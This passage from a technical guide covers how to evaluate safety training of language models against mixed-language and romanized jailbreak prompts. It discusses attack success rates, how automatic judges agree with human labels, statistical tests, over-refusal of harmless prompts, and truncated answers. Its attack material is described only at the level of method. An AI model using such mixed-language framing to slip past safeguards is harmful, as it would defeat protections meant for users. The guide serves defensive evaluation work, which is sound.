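If word replacement produced the training prompts, a language model or a bilingual writer should produce some of the test prompts. A model that does well only on word-replaced text has probably learned the quirks of that method, such as doubled pronouns and missing endings. Das and colleagues trained two Llama models on romanized mixtures of English and Indian languages, and both then gave the expected answer about 86% of the time. The larger one had averaged about 48% before this training, on a slightly different measure. Because the same process produced the training and test prompts, some of this gain may come from learning the format.

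Testing on language pairs that are not in the training data shows whether protection carries over to other mixtures. If the training data mix English with Hindi and English with Bangla, the test could add English with Tamil, and Hindi with Bangla. Each new pair needs both harmful and harmless prompts.

A second romanization program can produce some spellings the model hasn't seen. People can produce more by typing a request from its meaning, without looking at the generated version. For example, someone might type the passport request as "Mai apna pasport kese renew kru?" If the model does worse on the unfamiliar spellings than on the generated ones it was trained on, it has probably learned one program's conventions.

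Text from bilingual speakers is the best guide to how the model will handle real users, but it differs from generated text in vocabulary, grammar and spelling all at once, so a low score on it doesn't identify the cause. The other held-out parts help find it because each changes only one thing. To collect the speakers' text, speakers can rewrite the same test requests as they would type them in a chat, and a second speaker can confirm that the meaning is unchanged.

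Every test request should appear in English, in the other language's own script, in mixed form and in romanized form. Each form needs a separate score because an average can hide a weak result in one of them. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a test of how well models route requests in twelve languages, one model adapted from an English base scored 96.2% on mixed and romanized requests after fine-tuning, but only 73.6% on requests in native script.

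### Scoring refusal, unsafe answers and comprehension

A fall in the attack success rate can mean that the model refuses more often or that it understands less. Suppose a developer tries two training sets, A and B, and tests the model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless mixed-language requests. Each answer to a harmful request falls into just one category.

| | Before training | After set A | After set B |
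|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 60 | 80 | 30 |
| Harmful requests answered unsafely | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests misunderstood | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Harmless requests answered usefully | 75 | 76 | 35 |

Both training sets halve the attack success rate, from 20% to 10%. After set A, the model refuses more requests and still understands them. After set B, it understands only 40 harmful requests and answers 10 of them unsafely. That is 25%, the same share as before training (20 of 80), so its safeguards haven't improved. Command A+ looked safer on romanized Bangla, apparently also because it understood fewer requests.

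Yoo and colleagues scored comprehension by whether an answer was relevant. This works less well for refusals, because "Sorry, I can't help with that" gives no evidence that the model understood the prompt. Zhou and colleagues instead asked Gemini, in a separate step, to state what each prompt was requesting. Gemini correctly recovered both the request phrase and the subject in 70.4% of the prompts.

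A developer can compare refusals before and after training, counting only the requests that the model understood each time. However, training may change which requests the model understands, so the two groups could contain different requests. The developer should therefore also report the results for all requests.

Evaluators also need a rule for scoring empty answers. Gemini returned 18 of them, which Zhou and colleagues treated as missing. Ten affected their main comparisons, and counting those ten as non-refusals would have inflated two of the differences by 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points, which is large relative to differences of only about five points.

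### How reliable automatic judges are

Automatic judges seem to recognise refusals more reliably than unsafe answers. Zhou and colleagues had two people read 185 answers to harmful prompts, spread evenly over the models and prompt versions. The readers didn't know which model wrote an answer or how the automatic judges labelled it. The table compares each judge with the final human labels.

| Judge | Agreement on refusal | Kappa | Agreement on unsafe answers | Kappa |
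|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 182 of 185 | 0.92 | 178 of 185 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 183 of 185 | 0.95 | 177 of 185 | 0.76 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The human labels were "unsafe" for 15 of the 185 answers (8.1%), and Claude Haiku 5.5's labels were "unsafe" for 20 (10.8%). If both sets of labels had been assigned at random at these rates, they would have agreed on "unsafe" for 0.9% of answers and on "not unsafe" for 82.0%, or 82.8% in total (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). They actually agreed on 96.2%, so kappa is (0.962 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828), or about 0.78.

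When unsafe answers are rare, two judges can agree on almost every answer without agreeing on which ones are unsafe. The two automatic judges agreed on 99.2% of GPT-5.4-mini's answers, but one labelled five unsafe and the other 19, and only one answer was labelled unsafe by both. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.08.

The judges' errors were also lopsided. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled six answers unsafe that were safe according to the human labels, and missed only one unsafe answer. At those error rates, a true fall in attack success from 10% to 5% would be measured as a fall from 12.5% to 8.0%, a reduction of about a third instead of a half. This is a rough estimate, since the sample contained only 15 unsafe answers. A better audit would include more answers that a judge had labelled unsafe, then weight the results to match the full set.

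Using the same judge before and after training matters even more. In a pilot experiment by Zhou and colleagues, switching judges raised Gemini's overall rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same answers. The measured effect of translating the harmful phrase changed much less, from 11.5 to 9.9 points. Comparisons made with one judge are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

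Agreement was weaker in the Bangla experiment. Kabir and colleagues report 81.9% agreement on whether an answer was appropriate, which gives a kappa of only 0.56 because chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. Because of disagreement on at least one scored point, 70.6% of answers went to a third model.

Results in other languages are mixed. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 between its judge and human annotators in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, using only two labels, safe and unsafe. *IndicSafe* (2026) used four labels and had 18 bilingual annotators check 3,000 answers, with an average kappa of 0.64. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) found that judges usually matched people on more than 85% of answers to requests for misinformation, but did notably worse in Igbo.

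Replacing the judge model with fixed rules doesn't remove the problem. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used rules to detect refusals, and a check of 600 answers gave a kappa of about 0.68.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used automatic judges in multilingual research or with low-resource languages, and found that most used only one judge model. Only one paper combined several judges' verdicts into a final label. For mixed-language safety tests, a better minimum would be two judges from different companies, neither of which supplied the model being tested. People should also check a sample of the verdicts in every written form, because a judge that agrees with them on native script may not agree with them on Latin letters. Zbib and colleagues' judge was less reliable on Arabizi than on other Arabic text.

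### How many prompts the test needs

MultiJail's 315 prompts are enough to detect a large improvement but not to measure it precisely. Suppose one group of 315 prompts gives an attack success rate of 10% before training, and a separate group of the same size gives 5% afterwards. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 315 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 315) ≈ 0.041

The estimated fall is five points, but the true fall could plausibly be from about one to nine points. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many prompts in each group.

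Ten mixed-language versions of each request provide less evidence than ten times as many requests, because versions of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole requests, with all their versions, when calculating their confidence intervals. Developers who treat every version as independent will get intervals that are too narrow.

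Testing the same prompts before and after training usually gives a more precise result. In an invented example, unsafe answers fall from 32 to 16, or from about 10% to 5%.

| | Unsafe after training | Not unsafe after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe before training | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Not unsafe before training | 4 | 279 | 283 |
| Total | 16 | 299 | 315 |

McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose results changed. Here 20 improved and four got worse:

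χ² = (|20 − 4| − 1)² / (20 + 4) = 225 / 24 ≈ 9.4

If training had no effect, changes in the two directions should be about equally common, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Pairing also reduces the margin of error from 4.1 points to 3.0.

Pairing improves precision only when the same prompts tend to fail both times, as 12 did here. If none had, 32 prompts would have improved and 16 would have gotten worse, the margin would have been 4.3 points, and pairing would not have helped. McNemar's test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

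Researchers need to count changes in a filter's verdicts in both directions. Rastogi and colleagues ran the mixed-language prompts that students wrote for PLACES, along with English translations, through two safety filters. The table shows how often each filter's verdict differed between the two versions.

| Filter | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
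| ShieldGemma | 2.13% | 1.57% | 0.56 points |
| Perspective API | 5.27% | 4.97% | 0.30 points |

Rastogi and colleagues emphasise that ShieldGemma missed about 39% of the prompts it had flagged in English when they were rewritten in mixed language. That is a weakness, but nearly as many prompts that it had missed in English were flagged when mixed. Mixing languages made both filters less consistent, but it didn't make either much more lenient overall.

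Testing many language pairs makes a false positive more likely. If a developer tests 20 pairs at the usual 5% threshold and training has no effect on any of them, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will look significant, assuming the tests are independent. The Holm correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplying the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. It never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it.

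Correcting for multiple tests weakened one of the results in the component-translation experiment. Gemini refused 12 requests only when the request phrase was in Spanish, and two only when the harmful phrase was. The p-value of 0.013 would look convincing on its own, but it was tied for second-smallest among six tests, so the correction multiplied it by five, giving 0.065. A developer can lose less statistical power by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average over all language pairs, and treating the results for individual pairs as leads to follow up.

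### Harmless requests and ordinary ability

Over-refusal needs a separate test in each written form, before and after training. If refusals of harmless mixed-language prompts rise from 2% to 14% while refusals of the same requests in English stay at 1%, the model is probably reacting to the language mixing. If both rise by similar amounts, training has made the model more cautious in general.

One prompt in PLACES reads "Generate an image of a man holding igiya". "Igiya" is Hausa for "rope". A filter flagged this version as unsafe but passed the English one.

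A test with few harmless prompts can easily miss unnecessary refusals. If a model refuses none of *n* harmless prompts, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, using the same 95% standard. That is 6% with 50 prompts and 1% with 300. Zhou and colleagues used only 50 harmless requests for their comparisons. Their estimates ranged from −8 to +6 points and none were statistically significant, so they could not tell whether the effects they found on harmful prompts also applied to harmless ones.

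A fall in over-refusal isn't always an improvement. IndicGuard flagged fewer safe prompts when Kabir and colleagues romanized them (4.7%, down from 10.6% in Bangla script), but it also missed more unsafe ones, so it was probably recognising less of the text. Llama 4 Maverick instead flagged more safe prompts in mixed form (4.3%) and romanized form (3.7%) than in Bangla script (0.6%).

Refusal training can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *CodeMixBench* (2025) could reveal such a loss with its mixed-language versions of three widely used English tests, including 12,156 general-knowledge questions in 11 language pairs and 4,367 mathematics problems in four. But according to Das and colleagues, the text keeps each language's usual script. Their own test has 8,400 prompts and covers romanized text.

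Das and colleagues also measured how often models answered romanized mixed-language prompts mainly in English. The rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.6 and almost 100% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If the rate rose after training, that would matter to users who want answers in the language they write in, even if accuracy stayed the same.

Developers should measure their own starting point instead of relying on published scores. Das and colleagues report identical accuracy figures in every column for one Mistral model and two Qwen models, along with identical rates of switching to English. Three different models are very unlikely to match this closely, so at least two of the rows are probably copying errors.

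### Answers cut short

Most tests limit answer length to save money, which can change the measured attack success rate. An answer might begin with warnings and general background before giving harmful instructions. If the limit cuts the answer off before the instructions, a judge may label it safe.

This is a serious problem when the limit affects some conditions more than others. At a limit of 1,024 tokens, Zhou and colleagues found that 10.0% of one model's answers were incomplete, and the share differed by as much as 6.8 points between prompt versions. In the worst case, a gap of that size could create a false difference larger than the five-point improvement in the examples above. At a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.8% of Gemini's answers were incomplete, and the share ranged from 0.4% to 1.9% across versions.

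Differences in token counts between scripts can cause the same imbalance, as can training that teaches the model to explain its refusals or to answer in a different language. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri allowed only 256 tokens per answer. Kabir and colleagues had judges score incomplete answers as written.

Developers can record why each answer ended, report the share of incomplete answers in every condition, and regenerate those answers with a higher length limit. They should also check how much of each answer the judge receives, because the judges in the pilot by Zhou and colleagues were given at most the first 4,000 characters.

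### Symptoms and likely causes

| Test result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Good results on the training generator's prompts, poor results on another generator's | The model learned the first generator's quirks |
| Good results on familiar language pairs, poor results on new ones | Protection doesn't extend beyond the pairs in the training data |
| Good results on machine romanization, poor results on text people typed | The training data contain too few spellings |
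| More refusals of harmless mixed prompts, but not of the same prompts in English | The model is reacting to mixing, often because the data contain too few harmless mixed examples |
| Fewer unsafe answers and fewer refusals | The model understands less, or gives evasive answers |
| A large change in the unsafe rate after a change of judge | The two judges have different standards |
| An improvement that disappears with a higher answer limit | The old limit cut off the harmful part of some answers |
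| Significant results for one or two of many language pairs | Chance, unless the results survive a correction or a repeat on new prompts |
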